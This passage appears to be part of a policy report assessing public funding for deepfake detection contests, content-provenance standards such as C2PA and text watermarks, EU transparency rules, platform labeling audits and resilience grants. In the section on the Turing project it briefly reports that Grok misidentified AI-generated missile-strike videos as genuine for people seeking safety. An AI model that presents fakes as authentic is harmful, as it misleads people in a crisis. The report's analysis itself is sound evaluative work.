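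The audio challenge also provides a rare public score for SemaFor's work. The organizers set the difficulty of the first task so that two detectors from the program would have a balanced accuracy of 0.83, and only the winner did better. This is a good result for SemaFor, but the 0.83 depends on how hard the organizers chose to make the test, and it can't be compared directly with DARPA's targets of 90% and 5%.

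### How much accuracy detectors lose over time

The best evidence in these tests that detectors age comes from the comparison detector in the video challenge. Researchers at Drexel University trained it on older generators, including Stable Video Diffusion, and published it in 2024. A year later it had an AUC of 0.74 on the SAFE clips, while the winner had 0.93. At its operating threshold it flagged 32% of untouched genuine clips, and replacing it with the Naples detector would have reduced false alarms by more than half.

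Age doesn't explain the whole difference. The Naples team had also trained on older generators, such as CogVideoX and Open-Sora. One of the Korean teams used fakes from a single generator and about 2,000 YouTube videos, and still reached 0.88. A detector's design and training evidently matter as well. The leading teams mostly started from a general-purpose vision model that others had trained on huge numbers of images. Several also passed genuine videos through the part of a generator that compresses and rebuilds a picture. This produces a "fake" with the same content as the original, so the detector has to learn the generator's traces rather than the subject. A funder that wants detectors to last longer may get more from this kind of research than from collecting the output of each new generator.

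In the audio challenge, the winning detector's balanced accuracy was 0.97 on speech from ElevenLabs, a popular service that had been available for some time, but 0.71 on Zonos and 0.68 on Edge, two newer systems. It also scored only 0.76 on HierSpeech, an older but obscure generator. A generator's popularity may therefore matter as much as its age, because developers are more likely to have trained their detectors on speech from a popular service.

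Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection by Chandra and colleagues, tests detectors on fakes that people had circulated. It draws on 88 websites and covers 52 languages. According to Trapeznikov and colleagues, existing detectors did substantially worse on it than on earlier academic tests. It is more realistic than SAFE's collection because it includes the editing and compression that real forgers and platforms apply. But researchers can't tell from it which change caused a detector to fail, since the generators, languages, subjects and processing all differ from those in the older tests. Its labels may also be less certain, because the researchers didn't make the fakes themselves.

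None of these tests directly measures how long a detector stays useful. To measure that, a funder would have to freeze a detector and its threshold, then test it every few months on fakes from new generators, along with a fixed set of old items to check that nothing else had changed. This would cost little compared with building the detector, and the results would show when the detector needs rebuilding. SAFE's organizers could easily do this with the 2025 entries if the teams agreed. All 13 video generators in the contest date from 2025 or earlier, so the winning AUC of 0.93 is probably too optimistic for the same software in late 2026.

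Some government testing is moving toward current threats. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that the US Department of Homeland Security was extending its tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. These tests could be especially useful to banks, which rely on such checks when customers open accounts online.

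### NIST's tests of machine-written text

NIST's GenAI program, by contrast, had teams build generators as well as detectors. In the 2024 pilot, each generator summarized about 25 news articles in no more than 250 words, and the detectors then had to distinguish these summaries from ones people had written. In *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) report that 172 entities from 13 countries registered, but only 11 detector teams and six generator teams took part. NIST required participants to sign data agreements and could vet foreign ones further, which may have deterred some.

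In the first round, the submissions' AUC ranged from below 0.4 to 1.0 on summaries that NIST produced with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One team submitted both a detector that perfectly separated GPT-4's summaries from human ones and one that gave almost every text a score of zero. In the third round, a detector had an AUC of 0.008 against one generator, so it nearly always rated the machine's summaries as more human than the summaries people wrote. These differences suggest that a school or publisher can't choose a detector based on how detectors perform in general.

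NIST also measured whether a detector's scores could be read as probabilities. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the detector's score and the truth, where 1 stands for machine-written text and 0 for human text. Lower is better, and a detector that scores every text 0.5 gets 0.25. A detector that gives every human text 0.98 and every machine text 0.99 has a perfect AUC of 1.0, but its Brier score on human texts is 0.96, and a teacher who treated any score above 0.5 as cheating would accuse every student. Iyer and colleagues found several submissions with Brier scores above 0.25 on human texts and warned that reading such scores as probabilities could cause many false positives.

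Iyer and colleagues also concluded that detectors generally improved over the three rounds. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The number of outside teams fell from 11 to six, so weaker ones may have left. The tests also overlapped, since the second included all the summaries from the first and the third reused 270 from the second. Machines had written 1,503 of the 1,683 summaries in the third round, so the share of flags that are correct would be much lower in a typical classroom.

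The pilot is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old. It also left out texts that people write with some AI help, which are probably the most common kind.

For the 2026 text round, NIST added a third role, the "prompter." According to NIST's *GenAI*, prompters write instructions that get the generators to produce either accurate accounts or misleading ones that readers will find believable. Detectors must judge whether a machine wrote each text and estimate what proportion of the public would believe it. This is closer to the problem of disinformation, where whether people believe a falsehood matters more than who wrote it. NIST scheduled a dry run for September and October but set no dates for the main phases. In October 2026 it listed the text round and a contest on image watermarks as ongoing, with image and audio rounds still to come. The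 only results it listed were from the 2024 pilot.

### The British Deepfake Detection Challenges

The British government has focused more on finding tools that police and officials could use. The Home Office came up with the idea for the government's first Deepfake Detection Challenge in late 2023, according to *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024) by the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE). ACE is a Home Office unit that connects government with technology companies. Two workshops, one for policy advisers and one for industry and universities, helped produce five problems for teams to work on.

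The Accelerated Capability Environment's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* describes how teams worked on deepfake detection for eight weeks, using a collection of about two million real and synthetic items. The teams submitted 17 entries, and six teams demonstrated their work to more than 200 people in July 2024. Four went on to benchmark tests and user trials: Frazer-Nash Consulting, Oxford Wave Research, the University of Southampton and Naimuri. Their entries ranged from existing products to early prototypes.

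Narrowing 17 submissions to four trials was a reasonable use of limited testing time, and it gave the Home Office a way to move tools from a contest to real users, which SAFE lacked. But ACE published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the four were good or merely better than the other 13. It also didn't announce that any police force had adopted one of them. ACE acknowledged that test data more like real operational cases would have helped, and the lack of such data is a serious limitation for a contest meant to find operational tools.

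ACE applied that lesson to EVITA (Evaluating Video, Text and Audio), a government tool for detecting AI-generated content. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Office of the Chief Scientific Adviser had asked for recommendations on developing it. ACE built a smaller, reusable "gold standard" dataset and a repeatable testing method instead of collecting more data. ACE says this made EVITA's results easier to interpret, but it published no scores for this tool either.

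Part of the dataset was for testing detectors of AI-generated child abuse images. If a detector wrongly labels a photograph of a real child as AI-generated, police may not look for the child. Police told ACE that a single seized phone can contain up to a million abuse images, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would mislabel up to 10,000 genuine photographs on such a phone. Tests of these detectors should therefore report false positives separately rather than combine them with missed AI-generated images in one score.

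The second challenge, in January 2026, put teams under time pressure. techUK's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* lists an online event from January 5 to 30. After benchmark tests, 16 teams took part in a four-day live event at Microsoft's London offices, where the organizers released separate data for each of five scenarios at different times (Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on*). The scenarios covered victim identification, election security, organized crime, impersonation and forged documents, according to the Home Office's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. The Home Office counted more than 350 participants and ACE more than 450.

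Live scenarios can reveal problems that a benchmark misses, such as a detector that takes too long or gives results that an officer can't interpret. They are less suitable for comparing accuracy, because the outcome also depends on the people using the software. The organizers have published descriptions of the event but not the results of any team.

### The British evaluation framework

In February 2026 the Home Office announced a permanent evaluation framework for detectors, which it called the first in the world. In a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jess Phillips listed the criteria: accuracy, false positives and false negatives, resistance to deliberate attacks, and ease of use in investigations with large volumes of material (Phillips, 2026, *Disinformation*). These criteria are sensible, and SAFE's video challenge left out two of them, resistance to attacks and ease of use.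 The results are supposed to help the government and police decide which tools to buy.

Phillips refused to publish the framework itself. In another answer the same day, Phillips argued that adversaries could use the information to get around defenses. That is a good reason to keep the test items secret, but it doesn't necessarily apply to the results. SAFE's organizers published error rates for every leading team without releasing their data. Those rates did show forgers that filming a screen works well, but a forger with access to any public detector could find that out in an afternoon.

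Two days later, the UK Government said the results would set new standards for industry "once complete". As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published any results. Police buyers may have seen them privately, but companies can't compare their detectors with others, and taxpayers can't tell whether the tools have improved since the first challenge.

The government still says publicly that detection can't be relied on. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reported on December 1, 2026 that it had rejected calls for a ban because there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. SAFE's results support that view for automatic detection on social networks. They are less relevant to individual cases, such as a fake video in which the Conservative MP George Freeman appeared to defect to Reform UK, because Freeman could deny it.

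## Funding provenance: research, standards and law

Provenance software reads a record of where a file came from instead of inferring its origin from the pixels, which avoids the main weakness of the detectors in the SAFE challenges. Companies and broadcasters built the best-known standard for such records through an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Governments have so far done more to spread the standard through law than through research grants.

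### How a signed photograph works

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a real flood in Porto with a camera that supports the standard. Going by an explainer from C2PA and a later white paper, C2PA (2025), the picture would go through six steps:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel.
2. The camera writes a manifest, a record that normally travels inside the file. The manifest contains statements about the picture, such as the time and the device. It must include the hash and an action, such as "created" or "edited".
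3. The camera signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the private key can produce it.
4. The camera adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for whoever holds the key. Ideally it also gets a time stamp from an outside service. Certificates expire, and the time stamp proves that the camera signed before that happened.
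5. An editor at the newspaper crops the picture. The editing program checks the camera's manifest and notes the result. It then lists the crop in a new manifest, with a new hash, and signs that with its own key.
6. A reader's app recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones. If everything matches, the app shows an icon and the picture's history.

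A forger who paints a floating car into the picture changes its hash, so the app will report a mismatch. Writing the new hash into the manifest would invalidate the signature. The forger could sign a new manifest, but not with the newspaper's key.

None of this shows that a picture is truthful. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated flood. The history can also have gaps. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in one that does, the second program signs the cropped picture with no record of the crop. The file usually doesn't include the original picture, so the reader's app can't recheck the original and has to rely on the editing program's note that it was valid.

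The scheme is therefore only as reliable as the products that sign. C2PA runs a program in which manufacturers submit evidence that their products are secure, and each certificate records the product's security level.

### Finding a lost record

Anyone can strip the manifest from a file, and social networks often do it automatically. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest online, where software can find it from the picture alone.

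With a watermark, the newspaper's software hides an identifying number in the pixels before publication. If the picture later turns up without its manifest, the reader's app reads the number and looks up the record. A fingerprint needs nothing hidden in the picture, so it can't damage the picture and a forger can't remove it. Unlike a hash, it stays similar when the picture changes slightly, so software can search for the closest match. But somebody has to run a large database, and the search may confuse two photographs of the same street.

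Finding the record doesn't fully restore the protection. If the social network has compressed the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the reader can see what the newspaper published but has to compare the two pictures to notice an added car. A forger might also copy a watermark from a genuine photograph into a fake.

### Watermarks in text

Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a method Anthropic is adding to its models. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word and picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the pick. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the words match it more often than they would by chance.

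A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose the checker looks at *n* places where the writer had two equally good words. In human text, about half of the choices will agree with the key by luck. Suppose 70% agree in watermarked text. The gap, measured in standard deviations of the human result, is

(0.7*n* − 0.5*n*) / √(0.25*n*) = 0.4√*n*

With 20 choices, about 6% of human texts would agree at least 14 times by chance, so the test is too weak to justify accusing anyone. With 200 choices, fewer than one human text in ten million would agree at least 140 times. If someone rewrites half of the watermarked text, agreement drops to about 60% and the gap from chance falls to 0.2√*n* standard deviations, so the checker needs four times as much text for the same confidence. Real editing weakens detection more than this, because changing a word also disrupts the check on the words just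 after it.

Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. The watermark is also sparse in code and factual passages, where the model has fewer choices. Even a strong match shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether it wrote an essay or heavily edited it. A school would therefore need other evidence before punishing a student.

*Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compares six watermarking methods with two ordinary detectors on text from Qwen2.5 models. The paper finds no single best method. Ordinary detectors did better on short texts, and watermarks held up better when the researchers swapped individual words.

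### Who paid for the technology

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo verification company Truepic founded C2PA in 2021. Its specification drew on two earlier groups, the Content Authenticity Initiative and the Project Origin Alliance, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials*. The BBC gets most of its money from a license fee on British households, so some public money helped build the standard, though not through a research program. The founders had commercial reasons to take part. Adobe sells editing software, and a news organization benefits if readers can recognize its work.

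The watermark in Claude's text has a similar history. Anthropic traces it to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, and to a version that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Neither C2PA nor this watermark is good evidence that provenance needed public grants to get started. Funders of academic watermark research could still have contributed to either, but they would have to show which papers the companies built on.

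Public money has mostly paid for guidance, tools and tests. In 2024 NIST published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), which reviews methods of marking, authenticating and detecting AI content. Companies don't have to follow it. During the vera.ai project, AFP updated its verification plugin to read C2PA records. NIST now runs a contest on image watermarks.

Expertise from the vera.ai grant also helped shape regulation, which nobody had planned. According to EU DisinfoLab, Kalina Bontcheva, a professor at the University of Sheffield and vera.ai's scientific director, chaired the working group that wrote the EU's rules for companies on marking AI-generated content. The group concluded that forensic detectors, which look for traces in unmarked content, were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements. Bontcheva had directed a project that built such detectors,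 so this conclusion is unlikely to reflect an outsider's bias against them.

The rules also give journalists, fact-checkers and researchers free and unlimited access to the companies' detection tools, which vera.ai's users needed. The grant does not deserve all the credit, because more than 187 participants contributed to the text, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, and Sheffield had already worked with fact-checkers in WeVerify. But an evaluator who looked only at vera.ai's targets for software components and outreach would have missed the grant's contribution.

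### Article 50 and its code of practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to ensure that its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Organizations that use these systems must visibly disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

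These duties began on August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to mark their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That grace period has only just ended, so it is too early to judge compliance. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The amendment also banned AI systems designed to generate sexual images of people without their consent, a legal requirement for safeguards rather than provenance.

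The law doesn't prescribe a technique, but the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026) does. Companies that sign it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while others have to convince the national authorities that their own methods are adequate. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, who wrote the code, judged that no single technique was good enough for most content that people share online, so the code usually requires two.

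| Content | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Longer text in a file such as a PDF | Required | Required |
| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | Not possible | Required |
| Very short plain text | Not possible | Not required |

A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 words. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Bontcheva said the drafters had discussed the limit with major providers and that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. Fingerprints are optional under the code, and a company can't rely on them alone.

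The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata. The EU has therefore made a private standard close to compulsory without paying for its development. This costs taxpayers little, but it gives C2PA, an industry group, a good deal of influence over whose signatures count, because it keeps the list of trusted certificate authorities.

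Bontcheva and colleagues also say that the marks should, as far as technically feasible, withstand changes such as cropping, compression, screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming a screen, which was the hardest test for the SAFE video detectors. But they set no maximum error rate. Until recognized benchmarks exist, companies can test their marks by their own methods. They have to show the documentation to authorities on request but do not have to publish it. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organization, had asked for stronger public reporting rules in its comments on an earlier draft. An independent benchmark would be a good use of public money, because companies have little reason to publish results that make them look bad.

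Watermark detection tools don't yet work together, so a fact-checker with a suspicious picture may have to try each company's tool in turn. By February 2, 2027, signatories must do one of four things: adopt a common way to direct queries to the right tool, run a shared detector, add a readable notice to the content pointing to the right tool, or find an equivalent solution.

By November 18, 2026, 266 organizations had signed at least one part of the code, and 103 had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission. Those providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, whose chatbot Grok produced the flood of sexual deepfakes, isn't on the list, but the law still applies to its services in the EU.

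### Whether the labels reach viewers

AI companies have adopted the marks faster than platforms have learned to use them. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the partners for Google's watermark, SynthID. There is less evidence on cameras. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a marketing company's guide for advertisers, reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photograph it takes, but the number of phones that can sign photographs wouldn't show how many signed photographs reach readers intact.

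The best evidence on how well platforms label AI content comes from an October 2025 audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Indicator published 516 posts with AI images or videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labeled only 169 (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The middle column below gives its results. The last column estimates how many unlabeled posts would be AI-generated, assuming that one in five of all posts is AI-generated and that the platform never labels a genuine post as AI-generated.

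| Platform | AI items labeled | Unlabeled posts that are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 8% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 8% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 11% |
| TikTok | About 33% | 14% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 18% |

On Instagram, a missing label would lower the chance that a post is AI-generated only from 20% to 18%, so users learn almost nothing from it. Meta, which owns Instagram, announced its approach to labeling in February 2024, according to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). Indicator also found that Meta apparently wasn't adding C2PA records to output from its own website, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

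Provenance technology can work when AI companies and platforms both do their part. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled all the OpenAI content in Indicator's March audit. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. But the tests were easy, because Indicator used well-known generators and wanted the platforms to notice the content.

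A separate test by The Washington Post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that all eight platforms tested removed the provenance record attached to an AI video. Only YouTube added a warning, which it placed in the video's description. Once a platform has removed the record, outside investigators can't read it, even if the platform used it internally first.

The European rules are also weakest here. Signatories must try to preserve existing metadata when their AI systems transform a file, but those that run a social network or search engine are only "encouraged" to preserve it on those services. Platforms may also have a commercial reason to keep labels inconspicuous. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know something is AI-generated.

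Indicator later tested the companies' detection tools and reported in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (August 2026) that seven of 13 providers appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Of the other six, only one company's tool recognized all the test images from its own generator. Some providers may have been relying on the grace period, so repeating the test now would be more informative. One journalist did the March audit in a few weeks, and a government could pay for the same work every quarter for far less than developing a detector would cost.

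### Forgers who don't label their fakes

A common objection to provenance is that the people who do the most harm will not mark their work. The duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. WITNESS named openly downloadable models as a weak point in the draft code. The final version encourages developers of these models to build watermarks into them, but a skilled user may still be able to remove the watermarks.

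Supporters reply that provenance can be used to verify genuine content without the forger's cooperation. If a newspaper signs its photographs, a reader can confirm that a picture came from the newspaper and that nobody altered it afterwards. A dated signature would also expose many genuine but old videos that people share with false captions.

The reply is right in principle, but its strength depends on how many people sign. Suppose 5% of the pictures that claim to show a news event are fake and no fake has a valid signature from a trusted source. If *s* is the share of genuine pictures with such a signature, then

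share of unsigned pictures that are fake = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95(1 − *s*))

When 10% of genuine pictures are signed, 5.5% of the unsigned ones are fake, so a missing signature means almost nothing. It becomes a serious warning when 95% are signed, because about half of the unsigned pictures are then fake. A signature on a particular picture is useful at either level, so one newspaper or ministry can benefit from signing before others do.

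Article 50 does little to raise that share, because it requires companies to mark AI output but doesn't require anyone to sign genuine pictures. A funder persuaded by the reply should therefore help newsrooms, courts and public bodies sign what they publish, and pay for tools that let readers check the signatures.

Widespread signing would also hurt honest people who can't or won't sign, such as a witness with an old phone. C2PA says it doesn't want a two-tier system, but it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust unsigned media. Someone who films police violence may have good reason to hide when and where they were standing. The core standard doesn't require a name, and C2PA describes how a human rights organization could remove a witness's details before publishing a video. The witness would then have to trust the organization with those details, and viewers would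 have to trust its signature instead of the witness's.

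## Funding resilience: safety institute grants and public education

People will keep encountering fakes that detectors miss and genuine pictures that nobody has signed. Resilience measures, such as payment checks, crisis plans and lessons in spotting manipulation, limit the harm in these cases. Governments have paid for some of this work, but it is harder to buy and evaluate than a detector.

### Why resilience is hard to fund

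A detection grant produces software that outsiders can test, but resilience consists of many separate habits, rules and working relationships, so a resilience grant has no single product to deliver. DARPA could set SemaFor's teams a target of catching 90% of fakes, but a ministry can't easily set a comparable target for making the public less gullible.

No single organization is responsible for resilience either. Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* describes a fictional crisis from workshops held by the think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Customers can't see their bank records, the banks' phone lines are down, and people don't know which messages in their family WhatsApp groups to believe. By the end of the day, the financial system is close to collapse. Banks, broadcasters,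 Meta and the government would each control part of the response, so a grant to one of them would leave most of the problem unaddressed.

Regulators may have less power than people expect. In late 2022, the British government dropped plans to let Ofcom, the communications regulator, act against "legal but harmful" content, but kept a planned advisory committee on disinformation. That committee, the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), calls Ofcom's role narrow and warns that overreacting to disinformation could be more dangerous than disinformation itself.

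Most of the measures researchers have tried describe the threat, not how well a country withstands it. CETaS counted at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI helped to spread falsehoods, but a higher count could mean better monitoring. *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence*, from CREST, a British research center on security threats, uses case studies such as the speculation about the Princess of Wales's health in 2024. Such studies can show how a rumor spread but not how much harm a program prevented.

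Another approach is to rate fakes by the harm they could do. For its report *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact worked with the University of Westminster to examine 112 items that people in Britain saw between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 46 could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as violence, fraud or illness, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. Such ratings could help a government decide which fakes deserve a response. But the items weren't a complete or random sample, so the share judged potentially harmful (41%) can't be applied to all AI fakes.

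AI's share of disinformation also matters to funders. In Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, Sam Stockwell of CETaS puts it at only 4–5% in the 2024 European elections. If that is right, even a perfect detector of AI content would have missed at least 95% of the disinformation. Well-informed voters might have rejected some of it however it was made. AI's share may well have risen since.

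### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

Britain's AI Security Institute made the most direct attempt to fund resilience to AI. In May 2024, the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* announced grants for "systemic AI safety", meaning work on how society and its infrastructure can cope with AI, rather than on the models. A suitable project might, for example, intervene on platforms to limit the spread of fake images. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the first phase had £4 million for about 20 projects, and the rest of the £8.5 million was for later phases.

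The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000. The first phase therefore committed at most £4 million, less than half of the sum announced. The AI Safety Institute's original name for the programme was *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, but applicants were not due to learn whether they had been shortlisted until mid-December 2024, almost seven months after the announcement.

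The institute published seven themes but didn't assign each project to one. The table assigns them by title and stated aim.

| Theme | Awards | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Safe use of AI in high-stakes fields | 7 | Investment, hospitals, courts, hazardous industry, self-driving vehicles, learning from incidents, accountability |
| Workers and public services | 3 | Operators' skills, workplace risks, local government |
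| Security of AI infrastructure | 3 | Agents that control computers, agents in telecom networks, confidential computing |
| Disinformation and reliability of information | 2 | Disinformation during security incidents, tools for judging sources |
| Privacy | 2 | Wearable devices, working out where a photograph was taken |
| Interaction between AI agents | 2 | Competition and cooperation |
| AI decision-making | 1 | Choices with no clearly better option |

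A few projects could be classified differently, but two are clearly about disinformation. Together they could have received at most £400,000. None of the 20 projects is a media forensics detector. Coventry University's project on "synthetic data" is about training self-driving vehicles, not detecting fakes. No project title mentions a trial of the platform interventions that the government had given as an example.

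Most of the portfolio concerns accidents and poor decisions by organizations that adopt AI, so an evaluator shouldn't count the full £8.5 million as spending against misuse. The small number of disinformation projects could reflect the applicants' interests as much as the institute's. If 30 of 300 applications had been about disinformation, two awards would match the overall success rate. The institute could settle this by publishing the number of applications on each theme.

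### What the two disinformation projects produced

The Alan Turing Institute's project produced a CETaS report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, in February 2026. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident, according to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*. They mainly recommended a government plan with indicators to monitor and thresholds for deciding when an AI-driven falsehood needs an official response. They also wanted AI companies to share data with the government and show prominent warnings when people ask chatbots about an ongoing crisis. Officials could test such a plan in an exercise, which would give this kind of resilience work a more concrete result.

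The project also showed how AI can mislead people in a crisis even without a deliberate forger. *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), evidence to the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes how people used AI tools to sharpen blurry FBI photographs of a person of interest after the activist Charlie Kirk was shot in September 2025. Some of the tools changed the person's face and shirt. In June 2025, during the conflict between Israel and Iran, residents of Israeli cities were trying to find out where it was safe. In replies to users, Grok misidentified AI-generated videos of missile strikes on those cities as genuine.

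Stockwell suggested that Meta explore checking services inside its apps. Users of LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan, can send a link to a chatbot that compares it with existing fact-checks and can forward unmatched links to human checkers. The chatbot handled more than 230,000 submissions during the COVID-19 pandemic. That is good evidence that people used it, though it doesn't show how many changed their minds.

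There is no clear sign that anyone has acted on the project's recommendations, although Stockwell presented the work to officials and campaigners at the British Embassy in Warsaw. In October 2026, the government announced preparations for AI emergencies. The headline measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) cover cyber defense, reporting AI incidents, autonomous agents that cause harm, and testing new models, but they don't include a plan for disinformation after a terrorist attack.

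The other project, led by researchers at Oxford, McGill University and the Canadian institute Mila, produced data and software for estimating whether a website is credible. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) starts with a monthly map of more than 40 million web domains and about a billion links between them. A model then combines the text on a site, its links and how they change over time. A site that copies the style of a newspaper may still have unusual links, so this method could catch some fakes that look convincing.

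The researchers tested the model against expert ratings of 11,520 news domains on a scale from 0 to 1, and it reduced the average error from 0.162 to 0.107. In a second test, the model had to label sites as credible or not, and it raised accuracy from 56% to 85%. The second result is weaker evidence about disinformation, because around 650,000 of the 662,575 labeled domains came from collections for recognizing phishing sites and fewer than 5,000 came from the misinformation category. The phishing result could still be useful against fraud.

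A score for a whole website is also little help with a deepfake on X or YouTube, where reliable and unreliable people publish under the same web address. Kondrup and colleagues presented the work at a major data-mining conference in 2026. They have released their data, code and a tool for looking up scores, which satisfies the grant's open-source condition, but no platform or fact-checking organization has publicly reported using the scores.

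The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* gave a shared understanding of the field and the identification of promising directions for larger second-phase grants as its two main criteria of success. The institute doesn't appear to have opened the promised second phase by early December 2026, so researchers who had found a promising idea had no obvious next grant to test it on a larger scale.

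The same document mentions that the institute might shortlist some applications partly at random. If it did, it could estimate additionality unusually well by comparing the later work of similar applicants who were and weren't shortlisted by chance, and seeing how many of the unsuccessful ones did their projects anyway.

### How the institute's other grants compare

The Challenge Fund deals more directly with AI misuse. It covers attempts to bypass safeguards, AI-assisted cyberattacks and failures in critical systems, and it also paid for the Full Fact study. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the fund's size as £5 million. At its grant sizes, that is enough for 25 to 100 projects.

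Around June 2025, the AI Security Institute promised on its *Grants* page to make decisions within about ten weeks, while its other terms allowed 34 weeks for the process. It also offered monthly payments in arrears instead of a single payment at the end.

The Alignment Project is much larger. It funds alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, even as the systems become more capable. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. The institute's earlier announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, gives the same total but calls it funding "available", which could include money not yet awarded.

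| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | £8.5m announced; about £4m in phase one | £5m | £27m |
| Applications | More than 300 | Unclear | More than 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | Unclear | 101 |
| Awards | 20 | Unclear | 60 or slightly more |
| Largest grant | £200,000 | £200,000 | £1m |

The Alignment Project had nearly seven times as much money as the first phase of the systemic grants, and its average award was about £450,000. In each program, roughly one applicant in 13 to 15 succeeded. So the institute and its partners evidently raised far more for controlling AI systems than for helping society withstand them.

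But these proportions are a poor guide to how the institute ranks the two problems. The £27 million includes money from companies, charities and other governments, with £5.6 million from OpenAI alone. An AI company has more reason to fund alignment than a crisis plan for the British government. The totals also exclude the institute's own staff and the Home Office's spending on the deepfake challenges. A fair comparison would measure the British public money and staff time spent on each problem.

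Even the larger program is not guaranteed to continue. The institute first promised another alignment round for summer 2026, but by August it said a similar program was unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grant programs.

### A permanent network: EDMO

The European Commission has approached the problem of many owners differently, by funding EDMO, the network of fact-checkers and researchers, since 2020. The European University Institute in Florence coordinates the network, and its national and regional hubs also bring in media literacy groups. The first eight hubs, selected in 2021, had a combined budget of more than €11 million, or about €1.4 million each. Later hubs extended the network to the rest of the EU.

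A false story often appears in one language a few days before it reaches another, so a European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) hub that has already checked it can save others the work. Fact-checkers also know whom to call when a crisis begins, and a research project can't build those contacts quickly. But EDMO can't make platforms remove posts or share data with researchers, and its hubs depend on grants that the European Commission has to renew.

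EDMO can count fact-checks, reports and training sessions, but these counts don't show whether fewer people believed a falsehood. The Commission missed a good chance to measure this when the hubs opened in stages. Researchers could have surveyed people before and after each opening, both in countries that already had a hub and in those still waiting for one. That comparison is much harder now that the hubs cover the whole EU.

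### Media literacy and prebunking trials

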